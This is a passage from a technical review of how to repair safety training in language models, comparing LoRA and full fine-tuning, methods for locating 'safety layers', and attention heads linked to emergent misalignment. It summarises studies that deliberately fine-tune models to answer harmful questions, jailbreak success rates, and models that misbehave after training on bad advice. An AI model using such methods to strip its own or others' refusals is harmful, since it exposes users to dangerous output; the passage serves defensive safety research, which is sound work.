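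Repairing in rounds was less effective than training on everything at once. On Qwen, LoRA ended at 14.55% after three rounds, compared with 7.80% after the single run. On Llama, the figures were 1.50% and 0.45%. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Mou and colleagues point out that real attackers would adapt their prompts to the repaired model.

### What LoRA learns and forgets on other tasks

Earlier research on ordinary fine-tuning raised the same question about training strength. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on code and on maths, then measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three unrelated tests of commonsense and science. After instruction tuning on code, the average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA. After instruction tuning on maths, it was 0.559 with full fine-tuning and 0.567 with rank-256 LoRA. Forgetting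 depended on the rank. LoRA could also learn less of the new task, so perhaps it forgot less simply because it changed the model less.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on six classification tasks until both methods reached equivalent accuracy. LoRA still forgot less, but this advantage depended on the settings. At high learning rates, which make each training step larger, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 instead of twice the rank left task accuracy about the same but increased forgetting.

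LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with both methods, each at its own best learning rate, and LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. Mou and colleagues also used a tenfold difference, with 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, so these rates don't obviously favour one method. Neither rate is necessarily the best for learning refusals.

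LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the adapters covered the MLP modules. Attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, although both had about the same number of trainable parameters. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, where each attempt yields only about one bit of information, rank 1 was enough. These experiments measured loss or reward, not forgetting or safety.

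The same article gives a way to check whether Mou and colleagues' adapters were too small to hold the safety data. A typical training text contains at most about one bit of new information per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter. If the safe answers average 200 tokens, 4,000 of them contain at most about 0.8 million bits. Rank-8 adapters on all seven modules of Llama 3.1 8B have 21 million parameters and can store about 42 million bits. The harmful answers that remained after LoRA training are therefore probably due to the learning rate, the length of the run or the data, and a higher rank alone is unlikely to remove them.

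More recent results confirm that LoRA does cause forgetting, sometimes substantially. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a large fall in earlier abilities with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes that would disturb those abilities recovered about four percentage points, but stronger penalties made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well. In *Least but not Last* (2026), whether LoRA or full fine-tuning forgets less depends on the test. Full fine-tuning had a forgetting score of 5.3 and LoRA 6.6 in one set of runs, where lower is better, but full fine-tuning had 2.7 and LoRA 0.4 in another. The networks were small, with matrices 768 wide.

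### The orthogonal-subspace explanation

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's mild side effects by geometry. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

W = USVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input space. The matrix multiplies an input's component along each direction by the corresponding number in S and produces an output along the corresponding column of U. The original matrix W₀ and the update ΔW can both be decomposed this way. If the input directions of ΔW are perpendicular to those of W₀, the update adds nothing to the output for an ordinary input that lies along W₀'s directions. It changes the output only for inputs that contain the new directions, so safety training would leave other abilities unchanged.

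To check this, they took the eight strongest input directions of each matrix and calculated all 64 dot products between the two sets. The largest is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when they share a direction. For the matrices with the most overlap, it was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. They also found that LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers. But the size of an update is evidently a poor guide to its side effects, because LoRA refusal training changed the models' internal activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

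The measured overlap compares only eight directions with eight, so it can't establish that W₀ has almost no response to the update's directions, as the mathematical argument requires. Llama's query matrix has 4,096 input directions, which normally fill the whole space, so no update can be perpendicular to all of them. An update that avoids the strongest eight can still overlap with the other 4,088.

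Chance alone would also produce low overlap. The dot product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096 = 0.016, and the largest of 64 such products is around 0.04. A LoRA update acts on the input only through A, which starts out random. Unless training rotates A far from its starting directions, the update will be nearly perpendicular to W₀'s strongest directions, whatever the adapter has learned. Full fine-tuning instead builds its update directly from the training inputs, which probably lie largely along those strong directions.

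Comparing adapters trained on different subjects gives better evidence, because they all had the same kind of random start. Mou and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter for Llama on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 coding examples. Both overlapped more with the original model than the safety adapter did, and both harmed general performance more. Refusal training may therefore be unusually easy to keep separate from the original model. But there were only three adapters, and the finance and coding runs may simply have moved the A matrix further from its random start.

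Shuttleworth and colleagues found that new directions can cause forgetting. They defined intruder dimensions as strong directions in a fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the original matrix's directions. Such a direction can exist even though the original directions fill the space, because it can have a small component along each of them. LoRA models had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. RoBERTa models with more intruder dimensions forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker for LLaMA-2-7B, at 0.59.

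In a LLaMA-2-7B model trained on maths with rank-256 LoRA, they then scaled the strongest intruder direction in each matrix down to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down original directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

The two findings can both be true, because Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the output directions, U, while Mou and colleagues measured overlap among the input directions, V. An adapter could have little effect on most ordinary inputs and still disturb later layers when it does have an effect. But the intruder results make it hard to argue that an update is harmless just because its directions are new. *Least but not Last* adds to the doubt. Adapters that started on the original matrix's strongest directions had a forgetting score of 4.6, compared with 6.6 for ordinary LoRA, and those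 that started on weaker directions scored 2.1. Neither Mou and colleagues nor Shuttleworth and colleagues ran a direct test, which would force a full fine-tuning update to be perpendicular to the original directions, or make a LoRA update overlap with them, and compare the models at equal safety.

### Repairing deliberately damaged models

Mou and colleagues' comparison used released chat models with gaps in their safety training, while Zhang and colleagues repaired models they had first damaged on purpose. Zhang and colleagues used six methods to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answer harmful questions, then tried to repair each damaged model with each of the same six. Four were supervised: LoRA, QLoRA, IA3 and AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives more rank to the matrices that seem more important. The other two were DPO and ORPO. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning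 loss and doesn't use a reference model.

The DPO and ORPO runs also trained rank-16 LoRA adapters, so none of the repairs used full fine-tuning. The repair data were 950 examples sampled from safe-rlhf and 500 from hh-rlhf, both public preference datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models on 1,900 harmful questions and took the majority verdict of three judges.

Most repairs only partly worked. On Llama models damaged by LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA, the four supervised methods cut the harmful rate by no more than 20 percentage points when they used hh-rlhf. The larger safe-rlhf sample worked better. DPO was the most effective repair overall, except on models damaged by LoRA or QLoRA. On Llama, it generally caused a notable loss of ordinary ability.

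Repair sometimes made a model less safe. Gemma 2 had held up fairly well against every method used to damage its safety except ORPO. When Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the largely undamaged versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO, the harmful rate rose. The preferred answers in these datasets only have to be safer than the rejected ones, so a strict model that learns to imitate them may become more permissive. It is therefore worth measuring the harmful rate before deciding whether to train.

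Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train a Llama model on hh-rlhf after IA3 fine-tuning had damaged its safety. The repair lowered the model's average score on four tests of ordinary ability from 77.52 to 55.78. IA3 had not lowered this score (the original Llama scored 76.40), so the whole loss came from the repair. They attribute the loss to weaker instruction-following, and some of the lost points were probably due to answers in the wrong format, as in the MMLU results above.

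Models lost 22 points with LoRA here, but only one or two in most of Mou and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002 for the supervised methods, 20 times the rate that Mou and colleagues used, with the same ratio of α to rank, and trained for five epochs. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA loses its advantage at high learning rates. The data differed too, and no experiment varied one factor at a time, so the cause remains a guess. But it seems safe to conclude that LoRA alone doesn't protect a model's abilities.

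The two comparisons also disagree about DPO. In Mou and colleagues' LoRA runs, it improved safety less than refusal training but also reduced capability less, while Zhang and colleagues found that it improved safety more and reduced capability more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on varied safe answers teaches a model to copy their wording, whereas DPO teaches it what makes one answer safer than another. They also used a DPO learning rate three times that of Mou and colleagues' LoRA runs. Either paper's ranking of objectives may not hold under different settings.

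Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly damaged and repaired the safety of one Llama model, using ORPO for both and merging the adapter each time. Over five rounds, the damage became less effective, the repair became less complete, and ordinary ability declined modestly. Even swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the same dataset didn't return the model to its earlier state.

Shuttleworth and colleagues saw a steeper decline when they trained RoBERTa on six different tasks in turn and merged a LoRA adapter after each. At every rank they tried, the model lost earlier abilities faster than with full fine-tuning, and the loss was fastest at the lowest ranks. The three rounds in Mou and colleagues' test did little harm by comparison, but all three taught the same behaviour at a low learning rate. A developer who expects to repair a model many times has some reason to keep the adapters separate,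 as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend, or to retrain one adapter on all the data collected so far.

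## Finding the layers involved in a safety failure

An adapter on selected layers can help only if changing those layers can change the unsafe behaviour, so repair requires a way to choose them. Localisation means measuring which layers or modules take part in a behaviour. Researchers have localised behaviours by comparing activations, removing or rescaling layers, looking for layers that favour harmful answers, and copying activations from one model into another. Some also compare an aligned model's weights with those of its base version, mainly to correct an adapter that made the model less safe. These methods often pick different layers, even in the same model. Safety researchers mostly count layers from 0, so their layer 6 is the seventh layer.

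### Comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a chat model begins to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. They put every request into a template that always ends with the same token. The vector for that token is identical for all requests at the input, but after the last layer it determines whether the answer starts with a refusal, so the vectors for harmful and harmless requests must separate somewhere in between.

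They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions through four chat models and saved the last token's vector after every layer. They then compared 500 random selections of questions and calculated, for each layer,

average of [ ∠(v_n, v_m) − ∠(v_n, v_n′) ]

Here v_n and v_n′ are the vectors for two harmless questions, v_m is the vector for a harmful one, and ∠ is the angle between two vectors. The resulting gap was close to zero in the first few layers, grew in the middle layers and then levelled off. Li and colleagues took the layers where it grew as their first estimate of the safety layers. The base versions of three of the models had no noticeable gap at any layer, so the researchers attribute the gap to safety training.

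The gap could also come from differences in topic and vocabulary between harmful and harmless questions, so it doesn't prove that these layers detect harm. Li and colleagues argue that such differences would appear from the first layers, but the last token belongs to the template, and attention may need several layers to carry any information about the request to that token. The comparison with base models is better evidence, although base models lack ordinary instruction training as well as safety training.

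To find exact boundaries, Li and colleagues multiplied all the weights in a range of layers by a constant close to 1 and measured how refusals changed. Counting answers to harmful requests was too coarse a measure, because multiplying the weights in layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3 8B by 1.2 cut the count from 29 to 9, and so did including layer 6. They therefore counted how many of 721 harmless questions, many containing an alarming verb, the model refused. They moved the upper boundary until this count peaked, then did the same with the lower one.

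Llama 2 7B, for example, wrongly refused 169 of the 721 questions before any scaling. With α = 1.15 and the range starting at layer 9, the count was 227 when the range ended at layer 13, 237 at layer 14 and 218 at layer 15, which fixed the upper boundary at 14. With the range ending there, the count was 268 when it started at layer 7, 297 at layer 6 and only 189 at layer 5, so the safety layers were 6 to 14. The value of α has to be chosen carefully, because the counts barely moved at 1.05 and Llama 3 repeated itself senselessly at 1.5. On Phi-3-mini, weakening the layers (α = 0.8) and strengthening them (α = 1.2) led to the same range.

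This search assumes that the safety layers form one unbroken block. It also uses over-refusal as its signal, so it could select a layer that makes the model refuse more requests of every kind.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for a layer whose activations would identify training examples that weaken safety. They scaled one layer at a time, by 10% and 20% in each direction, and chose the layer with the largest change in refusals relative to the size of the scaling. This was layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 13 is just outside the range of 6 to 12 that the block search found in Llama 3, but they did not test layers 6 to 10 because they assumed that layers before 11 have no part in safety.

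### Freezing the safety layers during later training

Better evidence comes from a test in which Li and colleagues froze the safety layers and fine-tuned all the others. In comparison runs, they trained every layer, froze all the layers before the safety layers, or froze all the layers after them. One training set had 1,000 harmless examples, and another had 4,000 harmless examples whose answers opened with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, the answer is".

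The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the ordinary data and the second is for the agreeable data.

| Model | Safety layers | Before training | All layers trained | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6–12 | 5.77 | 44.42 / 42.69 | 9.62 / 6.15 | 59.42 / 65.77 | 37.31 / 33.65 |
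| Llama 2 7B | 6–14 | 1.35 | 10.58 / 58.85 | 2.88 / 6.73 | 33.65 / 70.96 | 13.65 / 50.58 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 3.27 | 18.27 / 54.04 | 5.58 / 6.35 | 19.42 / 57.88 | 19.81 / 44.42 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.77 | 40.00 / 87.69 | 7.12 / 3.27 | 34.04 / 65.58 | 35.12 / 58.65 |

Freezing the safety layers preserved most refusals in every case, with little effect on how well the models learned the new task. The number of frozen layers doesn't explain this, since freezing the five safety layers in Phi-3-mini protected refusals far better than freezing the 16 later ones. Li and colleagues also tried freezing an equal share of weights in scattered neurons that earlier research had linked to safety. With those weights frozen, Llama 3 trained on the ordinary data still answered 43.65% of harmful requests, almost as many as with nothing frozen.

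The later layers still seem to matter somewhat, since freezing them gave a lower figure than training every layer in six of the eight comparisons. Li and colleagues report that freezing only part of the safety range protected less than freezing all of it. But they did not test a block of the same length a few layers higher or lower, so the test is stronger evidence for a middle region than for its exact boundaries.

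The protection weakened when the training data contained harmful examples. With 50 harmful examples among 1,000 harmless ones, Phi-3-mini answered 59.4% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 8.1% with the safety layers frozen. With 200 harmful examples, the figures were 98.8% and 78.8%. Changes in the other layers can evidently override frozen safety layers. The damage in an unsafe model therefore may not be in its safety layers, and retraining those layers may not be the best way to restore refusals.

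### Removing layers and editing the ones that matter

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, searched for safety layers by deleting layers from the model. For each harmful request that the model refused, they removed a run of consecutive layers and lengthened the run until the model gave a harmful answer or produced nonsense, never removing more than half the layers. They gave one point to each layer in a run whose removal led to a harmful answer, and counted the layers with the most points over all requests as safety layers. Some models answered harmful requests even with all their layers in place, so Zhao and colleagues first gave those models a safety instruction to make them refuse.

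In all four models they tested, the safety layers were mostly early ones. They selected layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B and 4 to 6 in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues describe the Llama 2 selection as entirely different from their own, although both selections include layer 6.

Deleting a layer is a crude test because the layers above it then receive input unlike any they were trained on. If a model answers a harmful request after losing an early layer, the deletion may have impaired its comprehension of the request too much for it to detect the harm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some early layers are crucial for understanding the prompt. The scoring also gives every layer in a run equal credit, even if only one mattered.

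Their own comparison of activations points to later layers. They took 50 jailbreak prompts and changed as few tokens as possible to make a plainly harmful version and a harmless version of each. The three versions had similar activations up to about layer 10. After that, the harmless version differed sharply from the other two. The jailbreak stayed close to the plainly harmful request through the middle layers and separated from it only in the late ones. This fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion that models damaged by fine-tuning still represented requests as harmful but no longer refused them.

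Zhao and colleagues' repair, called Layer-specific Editing or LED, changes early and middle layers so that late layers stop favouring harmful answers. To find the late layers that need correcting, they multiply each layer's activations by the model's output matrix, as if the model ended there. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For layer l, they calculate

T_l = v_l(t) / max v_l

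where v_l holds the scores at that layer and t is the token that the whole model produces as part of its harmful answer. If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model produces "Sure", then T_l = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. In both Mistral and Llama 2, layers 29, 30 and 31 became the targets because they averaged above 0.5. The last layer's score is 1 by definition if the model always picks its most probable token, so high scores near the top are no surprise.

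They then train the safety layers and layers 13 to 15 on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, using the loss

−log P(y_safe | x_harm, h_t)

Here h_t is the activation at target layer t, so each target layer must produce the safe answer when decoded on its own. This is a representation loss, and the weights in the edited layers can change without the low-rank limit of LoRA. The data consisted of 200 harmful prompts. *DELMAN* (2025) reproduced LED as a baseline, training for one epoch and editing layers 9 to 11 and 13 to 15 in Vicuna-7B, another model of the Llama family.

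Before the repair, Mistral answered 64.8% of plain harmful requests and at least 85% of jailbreaks from each of five attack methods. LED reduced the success rate of plain requests to 0% and the average across the five attacks to 11.3%, while the MT-Bench conversation score fell only from 7.26 to 7.08. After LoRA training on all attention and MLP modules with the same data, 32.1% of plain requests and an average of 47.6% of jailbreaks still succeeded. On Llama 2, no attack succeeded more than 0.9% of the time after LED.

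Zhao and colleagues also trained LoRA on the safety layers alone, which did little against any attack except one. Putting an adapter on the layers that a localisation method identifies may therefore not be enough. They suggest that LoRA did worse than LED because its loss applied only to the final output. More training data improved LoRA considerably, so 200 prompts may also have been too few. LED and LoRA differed in loss and rank, and no run combined LED's loss with a low-rank adapter.

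Their test of different layers in Mistral is more useful for judging localisation. The middle column averages the success rates of four attacks.

| Layers edited with LED | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25.5% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 86.8% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 8.6% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 11.5% | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 24.4% | 6.78 |

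The deletion test did not select layer 13 as a safety layer, yet editing it worked almost as well as editing layer 4 and reduced conversation quality less. Editing layer 26 barely helped. The test therefore identified a good region but gave little help in choosing between its early and middle layers. Layer 26 may also have failed because it is only three layers below the first target, so its changes have few layers in which to take effect.

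### Finding and unlearning agreement in late layers

Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, edited the late layers directly. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, starts from the observation that harmful answers often open with a word such as "sure" or "absolutely". They decode every layer into vocabulary probabilities, much as Zhao and colleagues did, and add up the probabilities of a hand-made list of such words:

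S(l) = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_t P_l(t | x_j)

where x_j is one of N harmful prompts and t runs over the listed words. With 100 prompts, the score generally rose towards the output. It spiked at layer 28 in Mistral-7B v0.3 and across layers 21 to 24 in Llama 2 7B.

This score shows where agreement becomes visible, but the cause may be in much earlier layers. Late activations are already close to the model's final output, so they will contain "sure" whenever the model is about to output it, whichever layers led to that choice. The score also depends on the list of words, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. They did not always follow the score closely. In Llama 2, they edited layers 30 and 31, well above the spike.

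The next step exposes the model's weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues make a temporary copy in which the highest-scoring layer behaves less safely, and collect varied harmful answers from it. They then return to the original model and train only the selected layers to unlearn those answers. The loss has three terms:

L = L_forget + λL_random + βL_normal

The training loss has three terms. The first makes the collected answers less probable, the second trains the model to answer the same prompts with unrelated harmless text, and the third penalises changes in its predictions on ordinary text. λ and β scale the second and third terms. In Mistral, the trainable weights were the query and value matrices and the input normalisation weights of layers 29 and 30.

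The results were mixed. On Mistral, the average harmfulness score (on a scale of 1 to 5) fell on four of five tests, but the share of successful attacks rose on four of five. With the PAIR attack, for example, the score fell from 4.42 to 3.65 while the success rate rose from 62.5% to 75%. Perhaps the edited model refused less often but gave vaguer answers, which most people repairing a model would not count as a success. On Llama 2, most changes were small, and the success rate of one attack rose from 62% to 70%.

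Ouyang and colleagues found that more attacks succeeded when they updated every weight in a layer than when they updated only selected modules. In these comparisons they discuss only layers between 27 and 30, so they have no early or middle layer to compare against to tell whether their localisation helped. The weak results are consistent with LED's failure at layer 26, though the two methods used different objectives.

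### Activation patching and attention heads

Activation patching tests cause and effect more directly, and it can examine parts smaller than a layer. Researchers run two versions of a model on the same prompt, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and measure how the second run changes. The copied activation is often the output of a single attention head. Each layer has several heads, which use information from earlier tokens in different ways.

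Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used patching to test whether the same attention heads were responsible for misbehavior in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They had trained each version with a LoRA adapter on bad advice about a different subject (medicine, finance or extreme sports), and all three had begun to misbehave on unrelated questions.

They first needed a measure of misalignment inside the model. They took 50 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer, and calculated the average difference between the activations for the two:

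v_l = average of (h_bad − h_good)

This gives a direction for each layer l. They chose to measure at layer 23, where fine-tuning had moved the activations strongly and consistently in the bad direction. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations at layer 23 turned in that direction. The original model has 16 heads per layer, so they ranked 23 × 16 = 368 heads below layer 23.

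Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads in all three would be about 0.001. But the models came from the same original model, and every head in the top fives was in layers 17 to 22, just below layer 23, where the measurement was made. A head that strongly influences layer 23 might rank highly after almost any fine-tuning, so the overlap alone doesn't show that these heads cause misbehaviour.

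To test that, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's output while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five. They used nine prompts not used to choose the heads, with 16 answers to each.

| Training subject | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
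|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads did better than all ten random sets in every model, and the answers remained coherent. Since the random heads came from the same layers, the result can't be due to depth alone. The effect is less certain in the medical model, where the 95% interval for the difference between chosen and random heads ran from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

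Copying the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for bad answers, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable. The test used fixed answers, all written by the medical model, and doesn't show that the heads perform the same calculation.

These experiments don't yet show which weights to train. A head's output can differ because its own weights changed or because its input from earlier layers changed, and patching can't show which. The replacement method also needs the original model's outputs at every step, so it is useful for testing but impractical as a repair. The evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and nine test prompts.

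### Does localisation show where to edit?

Even a sound causal result may not identify the best layer to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, they gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers raised the probability again, and the size of the recovery measured how much those layers carried the fact.

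They then edited the same facts at different layers, mainly with a method called ROME. It adds a rank-one matrix to the MLP down matrix of one layer, so its update has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter in one module, though ROME calculates it differently. If p and p′ are the probabilities of a chosen false answer before and after the edit, then

edit success = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

A study of 652 facts found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in the model studied, success was even slightly lower for facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

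Part of this result is less surprising because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation probably came from its failure at that layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came when the edit used the same noisy prompts as the tracing, a task of little practical use.

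Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others have contributed. Refusal may work the same way. An adapter in layer 20 might produce a refusal regardless of what layers 6 to 12 did, as long as enough information about the harm reached it. An adapter placed before that information appears would have to detect the harm itself.

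The finding may not apply fully to safety. Hase and colleagues tested short factual prompts on two older models, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may give different results. They also compared tracing and editing for each fact separately, whereas someone repairing a model usually wants one set of layers for refusals in general. Averaged over many facts, tracing does point to early and middle layers, where editing works well.

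Results on safety itself support both views. The freezing test shows that localisation can identify layers worth protecting. But LED worked almost as well at layer 13 as at layer 4, although deletion had selected layer 4 and not layer 13. For Llama 2 7B, comparing activations pointed to layers 6 to 14, deletion to layers 4 to 6, and agreeable words to layers 21 to 24. These methods measure different things, so all three ranges could be correct, but at most one could be the best place to train an adapter.

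### A protocol for choosing candidate layers

These studies suggest a procedure that avoids most of the problems above:

1. Write about 400 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ as little as possible in wording. Include the type of request on which the model fails, such as jailbreaks. Use half the pairs to choose layers and keep the other half for testing.

2. Score every layer in two independent ways. One measure could be the angle between harmful and harmless activations at the last token, and the other the change in refusals when a layer's weights grow or shrink by 10%. The scores from LED and Layer-AdvPatcher both decode activations into words, so they would be a poor choice of two independent measures.

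3. Choose the layers that do well on both measures, and write down the choice before testing it. If the measures disagree, keep two candidate sets.

4. Test the choice on the remaining prompts. If an earlier, safe version of the model exists, copy its weights into the candidate layers and count how many refusals return. If it doesn't, weaken those layers and count how many of the remaining refusals disappear. Check the harmless prompts as well, because layers that make the model refuse both versions don't distinguish harm.

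5. Repeat the test with at least 19 random sets that contain the same number of layers. If the candidate set has no real advantage, it will beat all 19 only one time in 20. Haseeb and Tahir's ten sets allow one time in 11 for each model. If the candidate is an unbroken block of seven layers in a 32-layer model, there are only 25 other positions, so it is practical to test them all.

The number of test prompts matters too. With 200 harmful prompts, the difference between harmful rates of 20% and 40% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a test can detect an effect of that size. Nine prompts give much less certainty, even with many answers to each.

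A set of layers that passes these tests takes part in the behaviour, but Hase and colleagues' results mean that another set might still be easier to repair. Only training adapters in different layers can show whether one is. These runs are short enough for most people making a repair to try several placements, so localisation is useful mainly for deciding which to try first.

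## Choosing the layers, modules and rank to train

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared safety adapters trained in different parts of the same model. They also varied the rank and the modules, so their experiments are a useful starting point for setting up a repair. They didn't compare their chosen layers with random ones, and the evidence on that comparison comes from work outside safety.

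### Refusal training for three reasoning models

The AI company DeepSeek made all three models by training existing ones (Qwen at 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama at 8 billion) on the output of its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. This process, called distillation, taught them to reason at length before answering. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite research that found such models substantially less safe than the models they were trained from. Full fine-tuning on refusals restores safety but lowers reasoning scores, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

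Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes far more than it needs to. They measured the stable rank of its update to each weight matrix in the 14B model:

stable rank of M = (sum of M's squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The stable rank is 1 if M has a single direction and n if it has n equally strong ones. In most layers it was between about 40 and 100. Earlier studies had found that one or a few directions can control refusal, so most of this change looked unnecessary and might have caused the damage to reasoning.

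To test this, they trained each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning for five epochs or LoRA for ten. The LoRA adapters had rank 1 and covered only the MLP modules. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' answers to 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The reasoning tests covered competition maths (AIME 2024), difficult science questions (GPQA) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). The scores on these tests were average accuracy over eight attempts at each question.

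LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning scores close to those of the original models. The 14B model scored slightly lower on programming, the 8B model scored slightly lower on AIME, and the 7B model improved on every test. The pattern was the same with BeaverTails, a second set of harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted the model from every epoch, so readers can compare the methods at similar levels of safety. They can't do this with Mou and colleagues' single-run results. The AIME results are noisy because the test has only 30 questions.

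### Rank, modules and layers in the 14B model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest adapter that still worked. They trained each version for ten epochs and compared the best trade-offs between safety and reasoning, meaning the epochs that no other epoch of the same run beat on both.

Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and was at or near the best on GPQA. Adding adapters to the attention modules made little difference. Within the MLP, adapting only the up-projection worked about as well as adapting all three modules, and better on the two programming tests. Adapting only the gate or only the down-projection worked less well. This difference is unexplained, and the attention modules weren't tested one by one.

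The layer comparison used rank-1 adapters on the up-projections of 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapters on layers 17 to 32 gave a better trade-off than those on layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. They matched adapters on all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA and did slightly worse on programming.

The up-projection in this model maps 5,120 dimensions to 13,824, so a rank-1 adapter has 18,944 trainable parameters per layer. Adapters on the middle 16 layers have 303,104 parameters, compared with 909,312 for all 48 layers. Training the middle layers worked nearly as well as training all of them, with a third of the parameters, but the comparison doesn't show which would work better with the same number of parameters.

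The three sets of layers also overlap. The middle and late sets share layers 25 to 32, so replacing layers 17 to 24 with layers 33 to 40 was enough to lose the advantage. This is fairly good evidence that depth matters in this model, but little evidence of where the exact boundaries are. None of the three sets included the first four layers or the last eight.

### How surplus rank can damage reasoning

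Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a mathematical model simple enough to solve. A single weight matrix W has to perform two tasks: a base task, which stands for reasoning, and a fine-tuning task, which stands for refusal. The correct matrices for the two tasks are Θ_base and Θ_ft. Each task also has its own signal subspace, the set of input directions that matter for it. An input is

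x = z + ξ

where z is a signal of scale s inside that subspace and ξ is noise of scale σ in the perpendicular directions. The correct output depends only on z. Training starts at W = Θ_base and minimises the squared error on the fine-tuning task. Both tasks are scaled so that a matrix of zeros would have loss C.

Full fine-tuning ends at W = Θ_ft, where the loss on refusal is zero but the loss on the base task is at least C, so the model does no better at reasoning than a matrix of zeros. This happens because refusal inputs contain a little noise along the base task's directions. The correct outputs ignore that noise, so training gradually removes the weights that respond to those directions.

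A rank-r adapter can't remove all of them. Let r_ft be the rank of Θ_ft, the number of directions the refusal task needs. The adapter uses that many to learn refusal, and any surplus Δ = r − r_ft goes to erasing the base task. The theorem puts a limit on the damage:

base-task loss ≤ C × Δ / intdim(Θ_base) + o(1)

The intrinsic dimension, intdim, is the stable rank defined above, and the o(1) term shrinks to zero as the noise becomes small compared with the signals. Roughly, each surplus direction can erase one direction of Θ_base, and even the strongest direction of Θ_base accounts for only 1/intdim of the base task.

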